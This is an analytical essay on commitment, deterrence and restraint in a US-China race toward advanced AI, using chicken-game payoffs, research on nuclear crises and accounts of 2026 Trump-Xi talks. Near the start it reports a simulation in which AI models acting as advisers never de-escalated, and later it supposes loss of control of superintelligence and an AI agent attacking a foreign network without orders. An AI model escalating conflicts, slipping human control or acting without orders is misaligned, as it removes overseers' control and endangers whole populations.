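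The games don't show that governments behave this way. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy gave him assurances in return, whereas no model made even a symbolic concession. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained both leaders. The low rate of de-escalation is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings statistically.

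The simulation shows a risk for governments that use AI models as advisers, because a model may recommend restraint in ordinary tests but escalation when the same crisis has a deadline. A compellent threat usually needs a deadline, so it could lead a rival's AI adviser to recommend escalation. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the other details.

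### A locked-in race meets a red line

In a hypothetical AI race between the United States and China, American companies have borrowed so much to build data centers that there is a 50% chance Washington couldn't order a halt even if it wanted to. China has declared a red line, announcing that it will attack any project that hands AI research over entirely to AI systems, and there is a 30% chance that it would.

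Each government's decision could have looked sensible at the time. Washington might have thought there was only a 5% chance that anyone would start a war over a data center, which would have made allowing the lock-in worth 4.5 on average. Beijing might have seen ordinary commercial debt and thought there was only a 10% chance that Washington couldn't stop. With the payoffs in the table for chicken, and assuming that Washington stops if it can, declaring the red line would then have been worth about 5.3, compared with −10 for letting the Americans win.

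Both sides would have been badly wrong. At the true probabilities, Washington stops half the time. The rest of the time it can't, and Beijing must either attack or abandon its threat. The chance of war is 15%. The United States loses 16.5 on average and China loses 13.5, although each would have got 0 if both had shown restraint.

Better information could have prevented this. If Washington had known about the 30% chance of an attack before the lock-in, it would have had good reason to limit the borrowing, because racing on regardless would have been worth −23. If Beijing had known how tightly the debt bound Washington, it would have done better to stay silent, because its red line is worth declaring only if the chance that Washington can't stop is below about 43%. But each side may learn these facts too late to act on them. If Beijing had also handed its response to an automatic system that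 was certain to attack, the chance of war would have been 50%.

In practice, the collision might develop slowly. Beijing could begin with covert sabotage, which would give Washington time to recognize the danger unless it mistook the sabotage for a technical failure. But once Washington blamed China, voters who would have accepted a pause a month earlier might see one as surrender.

The two commitments may not conflict. The red line covers only fully autonomous AI research, and Washington might be able to stop that research without causing defaults, since companies could keep selling access to their existing models. But a president who had promised never to slow down for China would find stopping it harder to accept.

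## Whether commitment tactics favor the leading or the trailing power

Most of the examples so far have given both sides the same payoffs, but in reality one side is ahead in AI. A lead makes some commitments easier to arrange, but being behind can give a state more reason to fight.

### What a lead is worth

The leader reaches each stage of AI development first, so it can commit before its rival has a comparable project. Once its project is running, it can win by doing nothing, like Schelling's parked driver. It can also spend more, which strengthens its resolve if the spending makes the race more winnable.

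The leader may also be able to deny its rival inputs, as the United States does with export controls on advanced chips. Suppose the controls halve China's chance of winning even when the United States holds back. Pressing on alone is then worth 5 to China instead of 10, and China's critical risk falls from 10% to about 5%. But China may take the controls as a sign of how it would fare under American dominance. If it came to expect a loss of 50 instead of 10 from yielding, its critical risk would rise back to about 9%, and the controls would have gained the United States very little leverage.

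### What the trailing side has to lose

A trailing state that yields may be accepting its rival's dominance for good, while a leader that yields may only have to slow down and might even keep its lead. The table shows what happens as yielding becomes worse for the trailing side, with its other payoffs unchanged. The second column applies when both sides choose at once. The third applies when the leader has already pressed on and the trailing side must choose between yielding and risking a collision.

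| Trailing side's loss from yielding | Its critical risk | Chance of collision needed to make it yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 18% |
| 50 | about 17% | about 55% |
| 90 | 50% | about 91% |
| 100 | No risk deters it | No risk deters it |

The third column rises much faster because the trailing side is then certain to suffer the loss if it yields. In the last row, yielding is as bad as a collision, so even a full commitment by the leader can't make the trailing side yield.

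Fear can make the leading power hard to deter too. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control will build it.

Having more to lose doesn't help a state by itself. In the mixed equilibrium, how often each side presses on depends on the other's payoffs. If the trailing side's loss from yielding rises to 50, it still presses on 10% of the time, while the leader presses on about 17% of the time. The trailing side's average payoff falls from −1 to about −8, and the leader's doesn't change. The trailing side gains from having more to lose only if the leader sees this, concludes that its rival won't yield, and holds back.

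The trailing side also has an easier task, because it only needs to spoil the leader's project. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that an attacker can choose among many weak points in an AI industry, and that some attacks would cost very little. But the attack needs a reasonable chance of working. Suppose that stopping the leader's project without a war would put both sides back at 0, and that the trailing side would lose 100 in a war. If an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project, a state that would otherwise lose 10 should attack only if the chance of war is below about 5%. For a state that would otherwise lose 50, the limit is about 33%. If the attack has only a 10% chance of working, the second state's limit falls to about 9%, and the leader has much less reason to take the threat seriously.

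### Power and resolve in nuclear crises

Political scientists have similarly debated whether the stronger side or the side that cares more tends to win nuclear crises. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 pairs of opponents in such crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. He found weaker support for the idea that political stakes decide the outcome.

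Kroenig's explanation combines the two views. A state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run more risk. In the game of chicken, cutting the leader's collision loss from 100 to 80 would raise its critical risk from 10% to 12.5%. The leader would have to cut its collision loss to 60 to match the 17% critical risk of a trailing state that would lose 50 by yielding. A lead in AI might reduce the leader's losses that much in a war if it brought much better defenses, but it wouldn't protect the leader from an AI catastrophe that struck everyone. Kroenig's mechanism therefore fits the contest over sabotage better than the race itself.

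*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. The paper argues that compellence works best when a state can credibly threaten to seize what it wants and can carry out the threat with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons meet neither condition.

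These findings can be reconciled. Kroenig compared the two sides' arsenals and asked who won, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state change another's behavior. Superiority could help a state hold its ground without helping it make demands. That would be a problem for a trailing power that wanted to stop a project already under way, because demanding a halt involves a compellent threat. Covert sabotage might at least have few drawbacks for the trailing power. Stealing the leader's model would come closest to seizing the prize, although the leader would still have the original.

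Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps neglect how states get into crises. A state that can see a crisis coming will usually stay out if it expects to lose. The states that do enter are well matched, so their relative power doesn't predict the winner, and the outcome depends on how they signal during the crisis. Capabilities matter more when a threat comes as a surprise, because the target couldn't consider them beforehand. In an earlier paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024), they put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

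By this reasoning, the outcome of a long and visible AI rivalry should depend on resolve, while a sudden ultimatum after an unexpected breakthrough should favor the side with better weapons. The historical record can't settle the question for AI because nuclear crises have been few and very different from one another. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on outcomes, and attributes the disagreement partly to different crises following different logics.

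### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a bid for dominance undermines itself. They start from two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished.

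They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might keep its project secret. But its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably give it away.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning that it wouldn't risk an attack. But such a close race would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

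Better security doesn't solve the problem, because if China can't keep pace cheaply by stealing American research, it has more reason to attack. Tight security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

The argument depends on China believing that a limited attack would stay limited, because Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for China as losing the race. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game shows that players find this choice plausible, but unlike real leaders, they don't face the consequences of a war.

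The argument also depends on the first assumption. Fearon doubts that AGI would make a disarming first strike possible. He adds in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that even a vastly superior defense industry would give a country little power to coerce North Korea. If Chinese leaders agreed, an American lead would be less likely to provoke an attack, but also less valuable to the United States. Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the truth, since a government could attack because it fears a capability that its rival never acquires.

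### When preventive attack is likely

A preventive attack is one that a state makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways AGI might lead to one. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

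*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. Attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country to develop AGI.

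The finding about monopolies is a useful correction to Katzke and Futerman's focus on the trailing power as the attacker. One plausible explanation is that a state without AGI has to act on a forecast, while a state with AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have better means of attack. If so, a leader's red line against a second AGI project could be more believable than a trailing state's red line against the first. But the trailing state may also be more afraid of a leader that has AGI, which would make it harder to deter from trying to catch up.

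Both sides can make attacks on their data centers less attractive by dispersing them, hardening them and building spares, as Burdette and Demelash recommend. These measures help the side that is building by weakening the other side's threat to attack. An American government that wanted to deter attacks on its own data centers would therefore have reason to disperse them, and to worry if China did the same.

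### How the size of the lead affects risk-taking

Katzke and Futerman's third escape route shows that a smaller lead can give the trailing power less reason to attack, because it thinks it can win, but can also give both powers more reason to cut corners on safety.

Roussel and colleagues model the second danger. In their model, pausing is safe but slows a state down. When the two states are nearly equal and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race. With a larger gap, sometimes only the trailing state races. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the trailing state races because the pause gives it a small chance to overtake.

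In that situation the trailing state gains without making any threat. Its weaker position makes it willing to take a risk that the leader would rather avoid, and the leader knows this. If the leader promised to race regardless, it would give up the safety of pausing and might not change the trailing state's choice. But if both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause, no matter how large the gap between them. Some doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

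Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but increased the chance of a setback for a participant who won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

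Participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. This result is fragile, because it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). It also came from an exploratory analysis, after the data had supported neither preregistered hypothesis. The effect also depended on participants' choices in the previous round. Being ahead made an unsafe choice less likely for those who had chosen safe development, but this effect seems to have disappeared or even reversed for those who had chosen unsafe development.

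The opponent's behavior was a more reliable predictor. Participants were considerably more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. A leader that commits to racing might therefore provoke its rival instead of discouraging it. But the experiment can't show how people behave when one side's recklessness endangers both, because a setback affected only the participant who had taken the risks.

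### A gap that is narrow, uncertain or closing

The American lead is narrow, only some months, and is measured only on models that companies have released. If the public gap is six months and companies on each side keep their best models private for up to four months, the real gap could be anywhere from two to ten months. The United States also has more money invested and access to better chips, which will affect the size of the gap next year.

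Rivals find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies whose new capabilities become visible only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. The same would be true of governments.

Uncertainty also lets each side believe what suits its strategy. If Washington thinks its lead is ten months and Beijing thinks it is two, Washington may expect China to give up while Beijing expects to catch up. Each then has reason to press on, and each may see the other's commitment as a bluff. Kreps argues in her chapter that this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that faster, more open progress could be safer because it would give governments a clearer picture. Miles Brundage, writing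 in the same volume, thinks the speed of the race makes companies and countries cut corners. More openness might give governments a clearer picture without the speed that worries Brundage.

Which side has reason to act soon depends partly on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. If China is catching up, the United States has reason to make its threats while it is still ahead, and China has reason to avoid a confrontation. If the United States is pulling away, China has reason to act before its chances get worse. Suppose an attack on American data centers has a 50% chance of working today but only a 20% chance next year, because the United States is dispersing them. Using the earlier payoffs, a Chinese government that expected to lose 50 would accept up to a 33% chance of war today, but only about 17% next year. Dispersal makes the United States safer in the long run, but it gives China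 more reason to attack before the work is complete.

If automating AI research tripled the leader's rate of progress, the leader would make 18 months of progress, at the old rate, in the six months before its rival could automate its own research. A trailing power that expected this would treat a narrow gap as though it were already wide.

### Open and closed political systems

The United States is easier to observe than China. Beijing can read American laws, company accounts and court decisions, and can see whether Congress supports the president. This makes an American commitment more credible if it has broad support, and less credible if the opposition promises to reverse it. The chip controls show both effects, because Beijing could read exactly what they prohibited and watch Washington loosen them.

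A Chinese leader faces fewer people who can block a decision, which makes it easier to carry out a threat quickly but also to abandon one quietly. Outsiders know less about whether other senior officials would punish the leader for backing down, so even a real constraint may not convince them that the leader will follow through. The historical record shows no general advantage for open systems, since Downes and Sechser found that democracies' threats were no more effective than those of other states.

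Which power benefits more from commitment tactics may depend on what each government is trying to commit to. American companies' independence and their broken safety pledges make a U.S. threat to race more believable and a U.S. promise to slow down less believable. Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled, so Beijing may find it easier to order a halt but harder to prove that it has happened. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private company. If so, they would have less reason to fear an American victory or to risk a war to prevent it.

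A race could also change the rivals' political systems. Katzke and Futerman expect a successful American project to require speed and secrecy, and to concentrate power in the hands of the few people who controlled it. The United States would then lose much of the openness that lets rivals check its commitments.

### When each side gains

The ratings for late 2026 are judgments based on the public evidence.

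| Condition | Side it helps | How far it holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The trailing side can tolerate losing | Leader | Unclear; China has shown no clear public sign of racing to superintelligence |
| The leader commits first, and can't easily reverse the commitment | Leader | Partly; American investment is hard to undo, but policy has changed often |
| The leader can slow down and still stay ahead | Trailing side | Uncertain; a lead of some months leaves little room |
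| The trailing side can disrupt the leader's project without starting a war | Trailing side | Partly; data centers are exposed, but sabotage may only delay them |
| The trailing side thinks losing would be as bad as war | Neither, if the leader is committed too | Unlikely at present, but a breakthrough could change this |

In the race itself, these conditions somewhat favor the United States, as long as China believes it could tolerate an American victory. A Chinese threat of sabotage would be strongest if it demanded only a limited slowdown, which the United States could accept without giving up its lead. The more the United States strengthens its position by threatening permanent dominance, the more likely China is to conclude that yielding would be no better than war.

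## Making restraint credible and leaving a way to back down

A threat works only if the rival expects to be safe after yielding, so each side must also make its promises believable. Pledges, deposits, laws and machines can bind a government to hold back as well as to press on. But promises of restraint are harder to believe than threats, partly because of who gains by faking them.

In Slantchev's example of sunk costs, a tough government could prove it was tough because it lost less by escalating than a weak one would have. Signals of restraint favor the wrong government, because one that plans to race or dominate gains more from seeming harmless than a harmless one does. Sincere restraint is also risky. A country that slows its research to show good faith falls behind if its rival doesn't follow, and one that lets inspectors into its data centers may reveal how its AI works.

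### Why an aggressive government can afford to look restrained

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a case in which the United States may soon have AI powerful enough to dominate every other country. Rivals that feared this might attack first, so the paper examines how Washington could convince them beforehand that it would leave them alone. Restraint here means that the United States would still build the AI but not use it to dominate other countries.

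In the paper's model, a rival decides whether to attack without knowing whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and dominating the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 100 to avoid war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 150 because avoiding war also gives it the chance to dominate. Any sunk cost too high for the aggressive government would also be too high for the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from the spending. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

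Tying the government's hands can work better. If the government would face a penalty of at least 50 for breaking its promise, even an aggressive one has no reason to dominate. The rival can then rely on the promise even though it still can't tell which kind of government it faces.

A large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries might have no way to punish a United States that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a sincere government later becomes aggressive because of an election or the temptation of power.

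In the model, the rival should attack if it thinks the chance of such a change is greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If those losses are 100 and 150, the threshold is about 67%. If the rival could instead stop the project by sabotage, with an average loss of only 30, the threshold would be 20%. A promise of restraint is therefore more likely to prevent a war than to prevent sabotage.

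Doubt about the technology makes reassurance easier. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can give one country such an advantage and, if it can, a 60% chance that the United States will be that country. The chance of an American advantage is then 30%. Sabotage would be worthwhile only if China saw more than about a 67% chance that Washington would use the advantage against it. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain of the worst, but they think real governments will be less certain.

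### Measures the United States could take

The paper applies Quek's four kinds of cost to restraint and adds "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination very difficult or impossible instead of costly.

| Kind of commitment | Possible American measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public pledge, and a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Voters might forgive a successful strike |
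| Sunk and installment costs | Money for research on making AI systems follow their rules | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Reducible costs | AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise | A much stronger United States might not miss them |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | The United States might secretly build others |

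Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. But they can't yet make AI systems follow these documents reliably. A rival would also have to check that the American systems it knew about complied and that no secret ones existed. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large numbers of chips across the United States.

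The wording of a law matters too. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress, which never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might be shorter and involve no soldiers, so a law with that wording might not cover it.

Chips held abroad are a promising deposit because American companies could go on using them remotely. But the host would have to be willing to seize them from a country that had just become far more powerful. An automatic penalty would avoid this problem. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that would cut power to military data centers if the United States launched a first strike, but an enemy might trigger it with false evidence.

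The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for automatic penalties. Any participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions. Even an automatic penalty may therefore depend on other governments to enforce it.

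The paper acknowledges that deposits and automatic penalties lie far outside normal policy, and that it isn't obvious the United States should accept them. Milder measures also carry risks. Opening secret weapons programs to more oversight could reassure rivals or convince them that dangerous new weapons were coming. A country that can bind itself may face pressure to make unreasonable promises, just as a president who can trade away chip controls invites threats.

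### Mutual restraint and the problem of cheating

Mazarr proposes a less demanding kind of restraint, in which each government promises not to attack the other's AI projects. Both could keep building, and the United States would continue investing to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and disperse, harden and duplicate its own AI infrastructure. The two governments could cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

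Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan relies mostly on resilience. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side could retaliate after a first strike, and he wants each country to have the same ability after an attack on AI.

One objection is that restraint without enforcement rewards cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. The objection is stronger against restraint in the AI race than against a pledge not to attack. A large attack would be hard to miss and the victim could retaliate, but a state that no longer feared sabotage could safely pursue a monopoly.

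Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single step would let one country dominate. If he is right, each country would have time to respond to cheating by the other. But if progress were sudden, his plan would protect whichever country was racing hardest.

### "We hold back if you do"

A conditional commitment can provide some of the missing enforcement. If each side binds itself to hold back as long as the other does, neither can win by racing openly, because the other would race too. An unconditional promise to hold back lets the rival win by racing, and if both sides commit unconditionally to race, they collide.

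Washington and Beijing could each agree to ban fully autonomous AI research for as long as inspectors find the other complying. The agreement would need a starting date, because both sides could honor "we hold back if you do" while still racing and waiting for the other to stop. With the payoffs in the table for chicken, each side gets 0 once both have stopped, but a side that cheats without being noticed gets +10. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the chance of detection and on what happens next.

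| What happens after detection | Cheater's payoff | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides go back to holding back | 0 | 100% |
| The rival races and the cheater stops | −10 | 50% |
| Both race | −100 | about 9% |

The first row shows restraint without enforcement. The third row requires the least monitoring, but the rival would lose 100 by carrying out its threat, so the cheater may not believe it. A conditional promise therefore contains a threat that must also be credible.

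False alarms make honesty less attractive. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest side 10% of the time, and it must then hold back while its rival races. Honesty would be worth −1 on average, and the detection chance needed to deter cheating would rise from the 50% in the second row to 55%. Frequent inspections make cheating easier to deter. If a cheater could gain only 1 before the next inspection, a detection chance of about 9% per inspection would be enough. But this works only if the gains from cheating come gradually. If the last month of research brought superintelligence, a side that had complied until then might cheat.

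Each side would have to verify several things:

- The other's known data centers are not doing the banned research.
- It has no hidden data centers large enough to do it.
- Its government can make its companies comply.
- The inspectors' evidence is reliable enough to justify ending the agreement.

Governments could start with easier agreements. Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should begin with small ones, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

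### Ways out of a commitment

A government that has made an unconditional threat may want a way to retreat if it misjudged its rival. If the rival knows the government can retreat, the threat becomes less believable. How much this matters depends on how believable the threat was initially. With the same payoffs, the rival should yield if it sees more than about an 18% chance of a collision. If it initially sees a 40% chance, the threat can lose half its credibility and still work, but if it sees a 20% chance, the threat can lose almost none.

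**Ambiguous wording** weakens a threat from the start. Western governments clearly promised to defend West Berlin, but their obligation toward the rest of the city was vague, so they could accept the Berlin Wall without a fight. The Soviets probably counted on that. If a leader is certain to act unless he has a usable excuse, and a vague red line gives him one half the time, the chance that he will act is 50%.

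**Reinterpretation** means finding a reason the threat no longer applies, such as new intelligence about the rival's AI. This weakens the threat less at first, unless the rival expects the excuse. Voters may accept such a reason, as Levendusky and Horowitz found, but foreign governments will probably discount the leader's next threat.

**A third party** allows a leader to yield to someone other than the rival. During the Cuban missile crisis, UN Secretary-General U Thant asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the American quarantine. Khrushchev agreed, and could present this as a response to the United Nations rather than to an American threat. The possibility of mediation does little to weaken a threat if nobody can be sure that the mediator will step in, but if both sides expect a rescue, each may hold out longer. A mediator on AI would need the trust of both governments, which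 rules out many candidates. China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, for example, has 29 member countries but no major Western democracies.

**A private channel** lets leaders trade concessions without their publics finding out. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which gave Khrushchev something in return for withdrawing his own from Cuba. Kennedy lost little credibility with anyone who didn't know about the trade, but Moscow learned that he was willing to trade. Secrecy can also mislead later leaders into thinking that firmness alone succeeded.

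| Way out | Credibility lost in advance | Credibility lost after using it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Moderate to high | Low |
| Reinterpretation | Low, unless the rival expects it | Moderate |
| Third party | Low, unless both sides count on it | Low |
| Private channel | Low | Low while it stays secret; high if it leaks |

These ratings are judgments, and all of them concern exits for the side that made the threat. An exit for its rival has the opposite effect, because it makes yielding easier. If a face-saving formula halved the rival's loss from yielding, from 10 to 5, the chance of collision needed to make it yield would fall from about 18% to about 14%. A government that wants its threat to work should therefore help its rival find a dignified way to comply.

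### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu calls the result of the first meeting, in May, "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington emphasized deals, Beijing emphasized a doctrine, and they meant different things by stability. They signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

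U.S. and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September, alongside trade talks. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. But on September 24, the day of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Roytburg reports.

The summit then produced an agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarizes the White House fact sheet that gives the American account. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account. For the November meeting in Shenzhen, the table compares American officials' remarks with the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts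 to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology, September | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | The list of results uses "AI" |
| Dialogue, September | To discuss risks and benefits; next meeting by November | The same purpose; next meeting in November |
| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
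| AI risks, November | Agreement on some guardrails, without details | More communication and coordination on security risks |
| Military AI, November | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control; no separate military agreement mentioned |

The September accounts agree on everything important except the name of the technology. The difference over military AI matters more. Bessent gave the American version on television after returning from Shenzhen, as Lawder and Chiacu report. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". That phrase might not cover an AI agent that quietly sabotaged a data center. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

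These agreements are very weak commitments. According to the published accounts, they set no limits on what either country may build and provide for no inspections or penalties. Trump would probably lose little support at home by abandoning guardrails that he has often rejected in public. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, which may make it slightly harder for him to say the opposite, but the phrase is too vague to rule out any particular project.

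The strongest pressure to keep talking may come from trade. The September agreement also included a 30-billion-dollar reciprocal tariff reduction, so a government that walked away from the AI talks might worry about losing the tariff cut too. But neither account makes one depend on the other. The talks also didn't stop Washington from tightening its chip rules. Its remote access rule took effect the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen.

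The dialogue seems to be continuing. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the two countries had launched it. Patell and Guest call private assurances cheap talk, but they think regular diplomacy can renew a government's promises as its leaders and aims change, and can prepare the way for more costly commitments.

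The incident channel could be useful even if it binds nobody. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network without orders, Washington could warn Beijing before Beijing retaliated. Beijing might suspect a lie, but it would have an explanation to check and a reason to wait. Either government could also use the channel to propose a private trade during a crisis. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. A duty to report specified incidents within 24 hours would be a firmer commitment, because a government caught hiding one would clearly have broken a promise.
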